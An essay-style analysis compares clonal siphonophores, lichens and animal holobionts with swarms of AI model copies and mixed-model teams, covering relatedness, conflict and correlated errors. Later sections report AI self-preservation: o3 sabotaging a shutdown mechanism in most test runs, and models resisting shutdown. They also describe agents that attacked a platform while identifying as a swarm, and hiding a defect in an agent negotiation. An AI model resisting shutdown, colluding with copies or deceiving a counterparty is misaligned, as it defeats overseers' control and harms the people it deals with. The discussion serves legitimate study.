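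Howe and colleagues' 2022 argument applies best to animals like humans, whose parts can't survive separately, and less well to corals, whose polyps can partly support themselves. Siphonophores fall somewhere in between because they are built from repeated bodies, as corals are, but those bodies depend heavily on one another.

### Where conflict remains

Biologists disagree about how much conflict mattered when new kinds of organism evolved. J. J. Boomsma has argued that conflict played very little part in either the first multicellular bodies or the first insect colonies with permanent workers. Bourke agrees about multicellular bodies, because a small clone has had few cell divisions and therefore few mutations, but disagrees about insect colonies, where workers would have had different interests over who replaced the queen.

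Those differences can still lead to open conflict. In some bees, ants and wasps, workers lay eggs that other workers eat, and in some species workers kill the queen. Bourke notes that, by contrast, the other cells in a body do not destroy the germline early for their own genetic benefit. Likewise, a siphonophore's bells would gain nothing by destroying its gonads, because the bells' genes can reach the next generation only through them.

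A clone can still have conflict within its cells. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves to other places in the genome, and some genes get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm. In certain plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, because mitochondria are usually inherited from the female parent. Every cell in a body may carry the same selfish gene, so perfect relatedness between cells does not prevent these conflicts.

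The risk from mutations rises as a body grows, because more cell divisions produce more mutations. In a siphonophore, the growth zones are the most likely place for a selfish lineage to arise. A mutant lineage could gain by supplying more of the germ cells and less of the feeding bodies. To look for one, researchers could compare the DNA of gonads and feeding bodies from the same growth zone. A mutation common in the gonads but rare in the feeding bodies might be selfish or might have ended up there by chance, so researchers would need to find the same pattern in several colonies.

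## How do lichens and holobionts hold together without a common origin?

Relatedness can explain why a swimming bell gives up reproduction, but not why an alga feeds a fungus. The alga and fungus are unrelated, so *r* in Hamilton's rule is 0, and a gene that made the alga give up offspring to help the fungus would not be passed on through the fungus's offspring. Partners of different species need another reason to cooperate and another way to limit their conflicts.

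### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

In 1997 the biologist David Queller named two ways that a higher-level unit can form, borrowing words from the French revolutionary slogan. A fraternal transition joins similar, related parts, such as the cells of an animal or the zooids of a siphonophore, while an egalitarian transition joins different, unrelated parts. The best-known egalitarian case is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food. It descends from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell.

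Queller and Strassmann's slides *What is an organism?* contrast how fraternal and egalitarian groups begin. Fraternal groups start with interchangeable members, and their first advantage is economy of scale. Their members specialise later, by using the same genome in different ways. Egalitarian partners differ from the start, so they can divide the work at once. For example, a fungus that takes in an alga gains the products of photosynthesis without evolving the ability itself.

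The members of a fraternal group can also give up reproduction entirely, because their relatives pass on the same genes. Each partner in an egalitarian group must keep some reproduction of its own, which is all that "egalitarian" means here; the partners need not be equal. If a lineage of algae stopped reproducing to help its fungus, the lineage would die out, and its tendency to help would be lost.

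Kinship limits conflict in fraternal groups. For egalitarian groups, Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, emphasise two other conditions. One is co-transmission, in which the partners reach the next generation together, for example in the same egg. The other is some mechanism that stops one partner from gaining at the other's expense.

An example with invented numbers shows why co-transmission matters. Suppose a host carrying a mild strain of bacteria has 10 offspring, while a host carrying a strain that grows faster at the host's expense has only 7. If the bacteria can reach new hosts only through their host's offspring, the mild strain ends up in 10 new hosts and the faster-growing one in 7, so selection favours the mild strain. But if the faster-growing strain's extra growth also lets it infect five unrelated hosts, it ends up in 12, and selection favours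 it instead.

Even with strict co-transmission, when both strains live in one host, the greedy strain might take most of the places in the host's eggs. It would then do better than the mild strain although the host has fewer offspring, so a partnership usually needs some further control on competition.

Siphonophores contain egalitarian partnerships too, since their cells have mitochondria. The slides also classify sex as egalitarian, because it combines genes from two unrelated parents. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, gives most genes an equal chance of reaching the next generation, so they have little to gain by competing. A siphonophore's zooids are clones of one another, but the fertilised egg they came from combined unrelated genes.

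### Aphids and *Buchnera*

Aphids feed on plant sap, which is rich in sugar but poor in essential amino acids, the building blocks of protein that animals can't make for themselves. Most aphids carry a bacterium called *Buchnera* inside specialised cells. The bacterium supplies these amino acids and gets food and a place to live in return.

A mother aphid passes *Buchnera* directly to her young, whose cells take in the bacteria early in development. According to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*, this has continued for more than 100 million years. *Buchnera* now has only about 400 to 600 genes and can't multiply outside the aphid's cells. Aphids deprived of it grow slowly and are sterile.

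The family trees of aphids and *Buchnera* support this long history. *Integrating Host Phylogeny and Bacterial Detection Patterns Reveals Contrasting Associations* notes that they match closely, as we would expect if the bacteria rarely move between aphid lineages. *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* mentions rare exceptions in which another microbe has replaced *Buchnera*.

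Conflict between *Buchnera* and its aphid host stays low partly because the bacteria depend on the aphid's reproduction, so harming the aphid would usually harm them too. Queller and Strassmann add that the egg is a bottleneck, which keeps the bacterial population small and genetically uniform. Few rival strains therefore compete inside one aphid. A siphonophore starts from one cell, a stricter bottleneck that protects it in the same way. Relatedness still matters in the partnership between aphid and *Buchnera*, but among the bacteria rather than between the bacteria and the aphid.

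The aphid also has most of the control. *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis* explains that *Buchnera* has lost many of the genes that regulate growth and division, so the host largely determines how many bacteria it carries. But *Buchnera* populations are small and asexual and mutate quickly, which can damage processes that both partners need.

The partners' interests still differ over sons. Only females pass on *Buchnera*, so selection could in principle favour bacteria that harmed sons if this led to more daughters. Queller and Strassmann know of no such conflict in *Buchnera*, but it does occur in *Wolbachia*, another bacterium that insects and crustaceans pass on mainly through their eggs. In some isopods (a group of crustaceans), *Wolbachia* turns males into females, which can transmit it.

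Queller and Strassmann suggest that *Wolbachia* has kept more power to exploit its hosts. It sometimes moves between unrelated hosts, and its strains can exchange genes, which helps selection produce new ways of exploiting hosts. Transmission through eggs therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Queller and Strassmann regard an aphid and its *Buchnera* as a single organism, but they exclude captives, such as ants that another species steals as pupae and that grow up to work for their captors. The stolen ants' genes don't spread any further when the captor colony does well, so selection has never favoured ants that serve their captors. *Buchnera* can reach the next generation only through its aphid, so a mutation that helped the aphid produce more daughters would also spread the bacteria that carried it. That seems enough to distinguish *Buchnera* from a captive, even though it can't leave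 and its host controls its numbers.

### The lung lichen

The lung lichen, *Lobaria pulmonaria*, grows mostly on tree trunks. *Antibiotic-Induced Treatments Reveal Stress-Responsive Gene Expression in the Endangered Lichen Lobaria pulmonaria* lists its members as a fungus, the green alga *Symbiochloris reticulata*, a smaller amount of the cyanobacterium *Nostoc*, and many other bacteria. The alga lives in a layer just below the surface, where it makes sugars by photosynthesis. The fungus holds water and absorbs nutrients.

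Many lichens can reproduce by shedding fragments or special propagules that contain clones of both the fungus and the alga, so a successful pairing can continue into the next generation. But the fungus can also reproduce sexually by releasing spores that contain no algae, and the young fungus then has to find a partner where it lands.

Unlike a siphonophore bud, the lung lichen's fungus has to find a partner, which can be hard because it partners only with the alga *Symbiochloris reticulata*. *Discovery of long‐distance gamete dispersal in a lichen‐forming ascomycete* reports that few new lung lichens appeared on thousands of trees over about a decade, although the spores can travel far. The paper suggests that germinating spores may have trouble finding compatible algae, which they can't get from other lichen species in that area.

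The partners in some other lichens are less tightly bound. *Photobiont switching causes changes in the reproduction strategy and phenotypic dimorphism* reports the same alga in the lichen *Lecanographa amylacea* and in a neighbouring lichen of another species, *Chrysothrix candelaris*. There was no border between the two, and the neighbour often turns paler. The researchers infer that *Lecanographa* grows into its neighbour and captures its algae. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, one fungus takes algae from another, and the algae go on living with their new partner.

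*Sharing of photobionts in sympatric populations of Thamnolia and Cetraria lichens* found that even lichens that reproduce mainly by fragments can share algae with distantly related lichens. Their fungi may occasionally spread alone and pick up local algae. Established lichens might also take in new algae, as corals do, but nobody has proved this.

How a lichen reproduces therefore affects how unified it is. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) classifies living things by whether their parts form one working body and one evolutionary lineage. Its most unified class includes lichens that pass on both partners in fragments, along with aphids and their *Buchnera* and the mature man o' war. A lichen that has to find a new alga each generation wouldn't belong in that class, because its partners don't form a joint lineage.

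In one caption, Wilmsen and Kost describe an "aggregation of zooids" in the man o' war, which could suggest that separate zooids came together, but they correctly describe budding in the main text.

### Animals and their microbes

A holobiont includes all the host's microbes, whether helpful, harmful or neutral. So even a siphonophore is part of a holobiont, though its zooids are still a clone.

In *Holobionts and the Ecology of Organisms*, Skillings argues that most holobionts are more like ecological communities than organisms. A reef coral may carry 3,000 to 6,000 species of bacteria, and it gets most of its microbes from its surroundings. It can also change its algae. Algae from one group, clade D, do better in hot water but can hold back their host in cooler conditions. Young corals with another group, clade C, grow two to three times as fast as those with clade D.

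Skillings argues that natural selection can act on a holobiont as a unit only if the partners stay together across generations. He imagines two corals, each with its own alga, that swap algae during their lives. Both original partnerships end, but all four lineages can survive and reproduce. Because no lineage depends on a particular partnership, selection is unlikely to favour algae that make sacrifices for their current coral.

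Even if every species of microbe in an animal's gut helped the host, the species would still compete with each other for food, space and access to the next host. Human gut microbes also change with diet, and children don't get most of them directly from their parents. Queller and Strassmann conclude that a person and their gut microbes are unlikely to form a single organism.

Many animals need their microbes, but dependence can evolve without cooperation. If one microbe leaks a nutrient as waste, its neighbours can lose the genes for making that nutrient and come to rely on the leak, although the first microbe never evolved to help them. Bourrat and Griffiths make a related point in *Multispecies individuals* (2018), which compares two partnerships with the same core chemistry. They argue that only one is a candidate for a multispecies individual, because only in that one does the partners'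 reproductive success rise and fall together.

A more promising defence of holobionts is that a large host might control its microbes by choosing which ones to keep. Queller and Strassmann accept that this is possible but doubt that it happens often, since microbes evolve much faster than their hosts. They also cite a study of zebrafish where a model of chance and dispersal explained much of the gut community. The older fish did show some signs of selecting their microbes, so a host may have some control but not enough to unify the whole community.

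The debate is partly about which members to include. An aphid and its *Buchnera* can qualify as one organism even if the aphid also carries other bacteria that aren't part of that organism in the same sense. Skillings likewise accepts that some partnerships within a holobiont, such as the one between corals and the algae they pass on in their eggs, can be tightly unified.

The table compares a siphonophore's zooids with two groups whose members have separate origins.

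| | Siphonophore zooids | Lung lichen | Animal with its gut microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | One fertilised egg | A fungus, an alga and other microbes | An animal and many species of microbe |
| Type of association | Fraternal | Egalitarian | Usually a community |
| What the parts gain | A share in food, movement and reproduction | Sugar for the fungus, water and nutrients for the alga | Help with digestion for the host, food and habitat for the microbes |
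| How they divide labour | One genome produces different bodies | The partners bring different abilities | Species have different abilities, and many benefits are by-products |
| Do they reach the next generation together? | Yes, through the colony's eggs and sperm | Yes in fragments, no in fungal spores | Mostly not |
| What limits conflict | Relatedness of 1 | Mutual dependence, and joint transmission in fragments | Some control by the host |
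| Possible conflict | Selfish mutations | Differing interests when the partners reproduce separately | Competition between microbes and harm to the host |

### Does being a clone make a group an organism?

*Beyond society* (Queller and Strassmann, 2009) proposes defining an organism as a group whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have very little conflict. Organismality is the degree to which a group meets this standard. Under this definition, the parts don't need to be clones, come from a single cell, be physically joined or belong to one species.

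They measure cooperation and conflict separately, because parts that don't fight may not help each other either. This gives four types of group:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organism: a man o' war | Society: a human city |
| **Little cooperation** | Simple group: a clone of ordinary aphids | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle |

The man o' war ranks very high. *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University news release about the paper, calls it a "paragon of organismality". The high ranking is consistent with leaving clonality out of the definition. Queller and Strassmann assess cooperation from what the parts do, and treat relatedness as a possible explanation for it. If clonality were part of the definition, it would be circular to say that a siphonophore's zooids cooperate because they form one organism.

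The aphid and its *Buchnera* are unrelated, yet they cooperate closely with little known conflict, so clonality isn't necessary for that kind of cooperation. This holds even if an organism must have a single genome, because that definition only changes what we call the partnership.

Honeybee colonies are another example, but within one species. As Howe and colleagues point out, members of highly integrated insect colonies usually aren't clones. Honeybee workers police each other's reproduction, which helps keep conflict low. But Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual organismality*, note that rival young queens fight to the death before one takes over and the colony becomes highly cooperative. A siphonophore has no such contest, because its first zooid founds the colony alone.

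Clonality isn't enough either. In a clone of ordinary aphids, each one feeds itself and produces its own young. Queller and Strassmann's slides give the aphid clone as an example of low conflict and low cooperation. Many dandelions are clonal too. They produce seeds without sex, and their genetically identical offspring grow as separate plants, each gathering its own light and water.

Clonal cells that stay attached don't necessarily form an organism. *Tetrabaena*, a green alga, forms colonies of four cells that remain joined after division, but each cell can live alone if it separates. Wilmsen and Kost therefore classify the colony as a group of independent units and rank it well below the man o' war.

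Some aphid species cooperate extensively within a clone. The slides describe these social aphids as a superorganism with disconnected parts. Members of ordinary aphid clones are just as closely related, so relatedness can't explain why only some species cooperate this much. The reason may be that species differ in what an aphid loses and gains when it helps others. An aphid with plenty of sap, for example, may have little to gain from its sisters' help.

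An ordinary aphid is more closely integrated with its unrelated bacteria than with its genetically identical sisters, because the aphid and its bacteria need each other to reproduce, while the sisters can feed and breed separately.

The two axes also help explain siphonophores. Common origin explains their low conflict well, but it doesn't explain why the zooids cooperate so much more than a clone of ordinary aphids. The benefits of working together explain that difference. A swimming bell can't catch food, but it can carry the gastrozooids to prey and receive a share through the gut.

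Unrelated partners can reach a similar degree of unity, but they seem to do so much less often. Queller and Strassmann note that partnerships between species are common, but few become organisms. A clone's members have the same genetic interests from the start, whereas unrelated partners have to evolve ways of tying their success together. Lichens and holobionts are a better analogy than siphonophores for mixed-model teams in one respect, because their members have separate origins, but they give no reason to assume that such teams will cooperate.

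## In what respects are copies of one AI model like a clonal colony?

Two instances of one AI model run on the same weights, much as two zooids in a siphonophore carry the same genome. A short search found no published comparison between siphonophores and groups of AI models, so the analogy is tentative, and it fits some features better than others.

### The aspen grove

The nearest published comparison is to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that all grow from one root system. *The Pando Problem* (2025), an essay on what counts as an individual AI, points out that if someone cuts down one trunk, the others stay standing. In that sense each trunk is an individual. Counted another way, the whole grove is a single organism weighing about 6,600 tons.

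The essay also considers planting a piece of Pando elsewhere, or grafting a genetically different branch onto one of its trunks. Only the planted piece belongs to Pando if we go by ancestry, and only the branch does if we go by physical connection.

"An AI" is just as ambiguous. According to *The Pando Problem*, the term could mean one conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, or a family of successive models that keep the same name and manner. It could also mean a character, because one set of weights can play many characters, and developers could probably train a different model to play the same character.

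Pando's trunks all do the same work, so it is a good parallel for a thousand instances that each answer a different user. It is less useful for a swarm in which one instance plans, several write code and another looks for faults. A siphonophore is a better parallel for that swarm, because its zooids are clones with different jobs.

Pando, a clonal aspen grove, is a better parallel than a siphonophore in one respect. A piece of aspen can grow into a new grove, and a copy of a model's weights on another computer can be used to run a new swarm, but a siphonophore's eudoxids can't found new colonies.

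### Comparing the parts

| In a siphonophore | In a same-model swarm | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Well, though weights affect behaviour more directly |
| Budding | Starting an instance | Loosely |
| Differentiation by position and timing | Differentiation by instructions, context and tools | Well for jobs, badly for goals |
| Shared gut | Shared memory or messages | Loosely |
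| Mutation | Fine-tuning | Badly |
| Fusion with another colony | Adding another model | Badly |

**Genome and weights.** Copies of a model's weights can be more alike than the genomes of two zooids, because a computer can copy a file without error. A genome affects behaviour mostly by building a body, whose nerves and muscles then produce the behaviour, whereas a model's weights are used to compute every word it produces. The weights therefore fill roles that an animal divides between its genome and its nervous system, so we might expect shared weights to make instances behave more alike than shared genes make zooids.

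An instance is also less of a physical thing than a zooid. Every cell of a zooid contains its own DNA, whereas one stored copy of the weights can serve many conversations, and a single conversation can move between chips. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the philosopher David Chalmers's four candidates for what a person might be talking to when they talk to a chatbot: the model, the hardware, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a "thread". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which is close to what "instance" means here.

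A siphonophore bud grows out of the colony's tissue, which supplies its cells and food. An instance of an AI model starts when software runs the model's weights on a new context. Another instance may trigger this by delegating a subtask, but the new instance receives only what the software copies to it.

According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a developer can copy a model's weights alone, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages), or the entire conversation so far. In the last case, the two instances start with the same memories as well as the same weights. Zooids have no equivalent, since a new gastrozooid shares an older one's genome but not its current state, such as the food it is digesting.

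**Differentiation.** Copies of one model start out interchangeable, as members of fraternal groups do, and can take on different jobs without any change to their weights. This is the strongest part of the comparison. However, a mature zooid's body is built for one kind of work, while an instance that is testing code can switch to writing it as soon as its instructions change. Instances therefore depend on each other less than zooids do, unless the developer gives them different tools.

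A more serious difference is that instructions can change an instance's goal as well as its job. The same outcomes spread a bud's genes whether it becomes a bell or a gonad. But *The Pando Problem* describes a hypothetical case in which the same weights support both a polite, helpful character called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud. If a developer ran one instance as each character, the two could work against each other.

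A swarm's shared memory distributes information among instances somewhat as a siphonophore's gut distributes food among zooids. But an instance can ignore a message, misread it or act on a false one. A message can also change what its reader does next, unlike the digested food that reaches a zooid. Computing time is a closer match for food, since instances need it to run and may draw on a common supply.

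Many instances of a model exchange no messages. Thousands of separate conversations running on the same weights are more like eudoxids drifting apart than zooids attached to a stem.

A colony picks up mutations as it grows, but running an instance of a model doesn't normally change its weights. Two instances come to behave differently because their contexts fill with different material.

Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new examples to change how it behaves. Unlike a selfish mutation, the new version spreads only when someone chooses to run it. A swarm that includes a fine-tuned version is more like a mosaic than a chimera, because all its members descend from one set of weights.

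**Fusion and adding a model.** Two sea squirt colonies can fuse only if their recognition genes match closely enough, whereas different AI models need only a way to exchange text to work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude agent in 2030 that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult a service based on GPT-7, work alongside small Qwen agents and coordinate with the home assistant Alexa.

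These models exchange messages but keep their own weights, so the team looks more like a partnership between species than two fused colonies. The parallel is inexact because nothing in AI clearly corresponds to a species. Product names also don't reliably show which models are related. Arbel and colleagues note that Alexa currently runs on a custom build of Claude, so an apparent outsider in their story may be a close relative of the 17 copies.

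Despite its name, a mixture-of-experts model is a single model, not a team of different models. Some of its layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. Developers normally train the router and the experts together, and the experts have no instructions or contexts of their own. This makes them more like the tissues inside one zooid than like members of a colony.

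### Why Hamilton's rule does not carry over

Hamilton's rule multiplies relatedness by extra offspring, and instances of one model don't normally have offspring. Without them, the rule gives no reason to expect instances to help each other, even if their relatedness is 1.

Suppose one instance uses up its computing budget helping another finish a task, so its own task fails and the other's succeeds. If the two were zooids, we could ask how many more or fewer copies of the helper's genes would reach the next generation as a result. But developers and users decide how many AI instances run next, and those instances will all use the same weights whichever of the two did well. Hamilton's rule can't be applied here because neither the helper's loss nor the other instance's gain can be measured in copies of the weights.

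Natural selection could favour swimming bells that never breed, but no similar process has favoured helpfulness between instances just because they share weights. If instances help each other, it must be because of their training, their instructions or their situation.

Training could also make copies compete. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, instances attempt tasks and software adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Although the instances are perfect copies, the model may learn to help other instances if developers reward the whole group's results, or to undermine them if developers reward each instance for beating the others. In a siphonophore, by contrast, selection would work against zooids that undermined each other at the colony's expense.

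AI models compete with one another, since companies tend to retire models that few people use and build on those that sell. This is a little like selection between colonies. It could favour models whose copies work well together, but customers may also want an agent that bargains hard against everyone, including copies of itself.

Copies would face conditions much closer to those of biological selection if they competed for the means to make more copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers this possibility for emulations, software that imitates individual human brains closely enough to do their work. In an unregulated market, employers would keep adding copies as long as an emulation could earn more than its hardware cost. Wages would fall until they barely covered the hardware, and a slightly more productive lineage could then outbid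 the rest for computing power.

Shulman argues that a willingness to be deleted would give emulations an advantage. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for a short task, delete it afterwards and use a fresh copy for the next task. Employers could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Emulations that wanted to survive would resist, so lineages whose members accepted deletion, which Shulman calls superorganisms, might come to dominate.

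This argument brings back competition between lineages, but it still doesn't show that relatedness leads to self-sacrifice. A copy of a selfish person would start out selfish too. An emulation might accept deletion because it saw a copy's survival as its own, or because it cared more about a cause than about itself, as some soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other. If A makes B and C and cares about both equally, A's wishes are best served when B and C also care about both equally.

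Copies would also change as they had different experiences. Shulman suggests limiting this by deleting them after a while and starting again from the saved state. Each new siphonophore colony also starts from a uniform source, the fertilised egg, but the egg can pass on a mutation that selection can then act against, whereas a reset discards the changes. Present-day instances often get a similar reset without needing to consent, because a new conversation starts without the old context unless the software has saved it.

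In the abstract of a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extends the idea to intelligent programs in general and compares the resulting groups to social insects. That comparison fits the origin of only some of these groups. In the short wiki entry *Superorganism*, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012) note that such a group could consist of scans of many people or many copies of one scan. Only a group of copies would be a clonal collective, and a siphonophore is a better match for it than an ant colony.

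### Two copies with two clients

A simple negotiation shows the difference between shared weights and shared goals. One client wants to sell a bicycle for anything above $40, and another would pay up to $100 for it. Two instances of the same model represent them, each with the same instruction to maximise its client's profit.

If the price is *p* dollars, the seller's profit is *p* − 40 and the buyer's is 100 − *p*. The total is always $60, so every extra dollar for one client comes from the other. The instances have the same weights and the same instruction, but their goals conflict because "your client" refers to a different person for each.

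If the instruction is instead to "maximise the clients' joint profit", any sale at a price between $40 and $100 gives the same total, so the instances have no conflict over the price.

The instruction also affects what they have reason to tell each other. Suppose the clients have already agreed on $70, but the bicycle has a hidden fault that would cost the buyer $30 to repair and the seller only $10.

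| | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller hides the fault | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Seller repairs the fault | $20 | $30 | $50 |

An instance working only for the seller does better by hiding the fault, but one working to maximize joint profit should disclose it and recommend the repair.

The example assumes that the instances follow their instructions closely. A model trained to be honest might disclose the fault whatever its instructions, and because both copies have the same training, the buyer's agent would probably be honest too. Shared weights can therefore make a conflict milder, but they can also make it worse if both copies tend to bargain hard and neither gives way.

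Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if it counts as achieved only when a particular agent achieves it. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. They suggest that a model trained to be helpful might likewise aim to be the one that helps the user, rather than just to make sure the user gets help. If such a model were copied, each copy would aim to be the one that helps, so the copies would not share a single goal.

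Copies of a model might still coordinate more easily because they can predict each other. *The Pando Problem* argues that if one AI predicts what a similar AI will do, it may treat this as evidence about what it will do itself, so the two could act together without exchanging messages. The essay illustrates this by asking readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fence. A real fight is hard to stage because the reader already knows too much about what each hand will do.

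That illustrates well how prediction can weaken competition, but the two hands belong to one person with one set of memories. The agents in the bicycle sale have separate contexts, and neither has access to the other client's limit. Even if each predicted the other's next offer correctly, one would still be negotiating for a higher price and the other for a lower one.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run a real market of this kind, called *Project Deal*, among employees at its San Francisco office. For a week, Claude agents represented both the buyers and the sellers. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Claude first asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate.

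Anthropic also wanted to find out whether stronger models would get better deals, so the market was not simply a test of identical copies. One agent wrote that some goods were going to "a fellow Claude". We can't tell from this friendly remark whether the agent gave up any of its client's money.

### How many agents are there?

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, ask whether the 17 copies in their story count as one agent or 17. The answer matters for any law that penalises AI agents for causing harm, because penalising the wrong agent won't deter the one responsible. They say an AI has a "goal" if it behaves as if it were pursuing something, whether or not it is conscious.

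They explain their approach with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, they will let one take the punishment while the other carries on. The law should then treat them as one agent and penalise both.

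By this standard, the bicycle negotiators are two agents when each works for its own client and one when they work for joint profit, even though their weights are the same in both cases. Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism likewise does not consider ancestry.

The standard is harder to apply to a real swarm, because the way instances behave doesn't always show whether they share a goal. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an "A-corp", owned by people and run by AIs. The AIs would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, because if they misjudged, they could lose the computing power and money they needed. This might sort AIs into groups without anyone counting them, but it relies on AIs being able to judge each other's goals, which may be nearly as hard for them as it is for us.

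It also matters whether an AI treats its copies as part of itself. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this may not work as intended if the agent resisting shutdown is a single conversation or a swarm rather than the weights.

Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies as they do about themselves. They may be right, but the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more final. A better test would give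 two groups of instances the same warning and tell only one group that other copies existed.

An instance's description of itself may also depend on who it is talking to. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* (2026) looks at messages and reasoning in which the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face used the words "swarm", "collective" and "peers". The essay suggests that the idea of being a swarm could have spread through the agents' message board and led them to put the group's interests before their own tasks. It draws on *The Artificial Self*, a study by Douglas and colleagues, which found that models can identify with their weights, a single instance, a character or a model family. What they identify with changes easily and can affect their behaviour.

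This is a hypothesis about a few published excerpts, and the essay recommends checking it against the full transcripts. A reader suggested in the comments that the agents may instead have helped each other because they expected help in return. One excerpt fits both explanations, since the agent notes that helping a peer won't benefit its own task but might lead to a method that others can use.

Either way, siphonophores have nothing similar. Descent fixes a zooid's relatedness to its colony, so no message can change it. If the hypothesis is right, a few words on a message board could change how far an AI instance acts for the group without changing its weights.

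### Degrees of shared origin

The distinction between a same-model swarm and a mixed-model team is less sharp than the distinction between one egg and two. Models can share an origin to different degrees:

- Instances of one model have all their weights in common.
- Two versions fine-tuned from one base model start with the same weights and then diverge.
- A distilled model learns to imitate another model's outputs. It may have none of the other model's weights, even though much of its behaviour comes from that model.
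- Models that different companies train separately may have learned from many of the same texts.

Distillation has no good equivalent in the biology of clones. It is more like an apprentice picking up a teacher's habits than a colony growing a bud. *The Pando Problem* describes something similar, suggesting that developers could recreate one model's character by fine-tuning a different model on enough examples. The character would then continue in weights that had a different origin. The essay compares this to Tibetan Buddhist lamas who are recognised in childhood as reincarnations of earlier lamas and raised as if they were the same people.

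No single number like relatedness (*r*) can rank these relationships between models. Genes follow known rules of inheritance, so we can say that full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 without knowing what any of the genes do. Models have no such rule, and different measures of their similarity can give different rankings.

Suppose one developer fine-tunes model A, changing only 1% of its weights, and the new version refuses most of the requests that A would accept. Suppose another developer distils A into a model with entirely different weights that gives the same answer as A nine times out of ten. The fine-tuned model is closer to A by descent, and the distilled model is closer in behaviour. Closeness in behaviour probably matters more for predicting whether two agents will make the same mistakes.

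Even models that share no weights can be alike. *The Pando Problem* notes that most leading AIs have similar designs and training and are vulnerable to some of the same attacks, and it suggests that together they might act as a loosely coordinated superorganism. Models can share a weakness without sharing a goal. But overlapping training may well give separately built models similar habits, so a team of models from three companies could be less varied than it looks. An experiment that compared such a team with a swarm of copies might then find little difference, even if common training had a strong effect on both.

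## Do copies of one model behave differently from teams of different models?

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. Different models share fewer mistakes, but still far more than they would by chance. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which several agents answer the same question and someone combines their answers. These tests measure errors rather than goals, so they provide little evidence about whether copies would help each other.

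### Three agents and a vote

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority can be wrong in two ways:

- Exactly two agents are wrong: 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096. The 3 is there because any of the three could be the one that is right.
- All three are wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent.

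Real agents fall in between. As a simple model, suppose all three give the same answer on 39% of questions and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong 0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 10.4% = 14.1% of the time. In this model, 0.39 is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide.

A team's error rate depends on how accurate its members are as well as how independent their errors are. Suppose one agent is wrong 10% of the time, two others are each wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong 13.2% of the time, which is much better than the members' average of 23.3% but worse than the best member alone. Three copies of the best agent would be wrong 10% of the time if they always erred together and 2.8% if they erred independently. A study that compares a mixed team only with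 its average member can therefore make mixing look better than it is.

### How much do copies err together?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models with published weights gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, in teams of 2 to 30 copies that had not yet communicated. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 1,000 is off by one when the correct answer is 100.

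Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a random remainder. Averaging the copies' answers removes only the remainder. If the truth is 1,000 and a model's answers centre on 100,000, adding more copies brings the team's average closer to 100,000.

The shared part made up about 91% of the variation in errors for the typical model. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. A standard formula converts these figures into an equivalent number of independent answers, where *N* is the number of answers and *ρ* is their correlation:

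*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Answers from one model have a correlation of 0.906, so thirty of them are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.10 independent answers. Different models are clearly less alike than copies, but thirty of their answers are still equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

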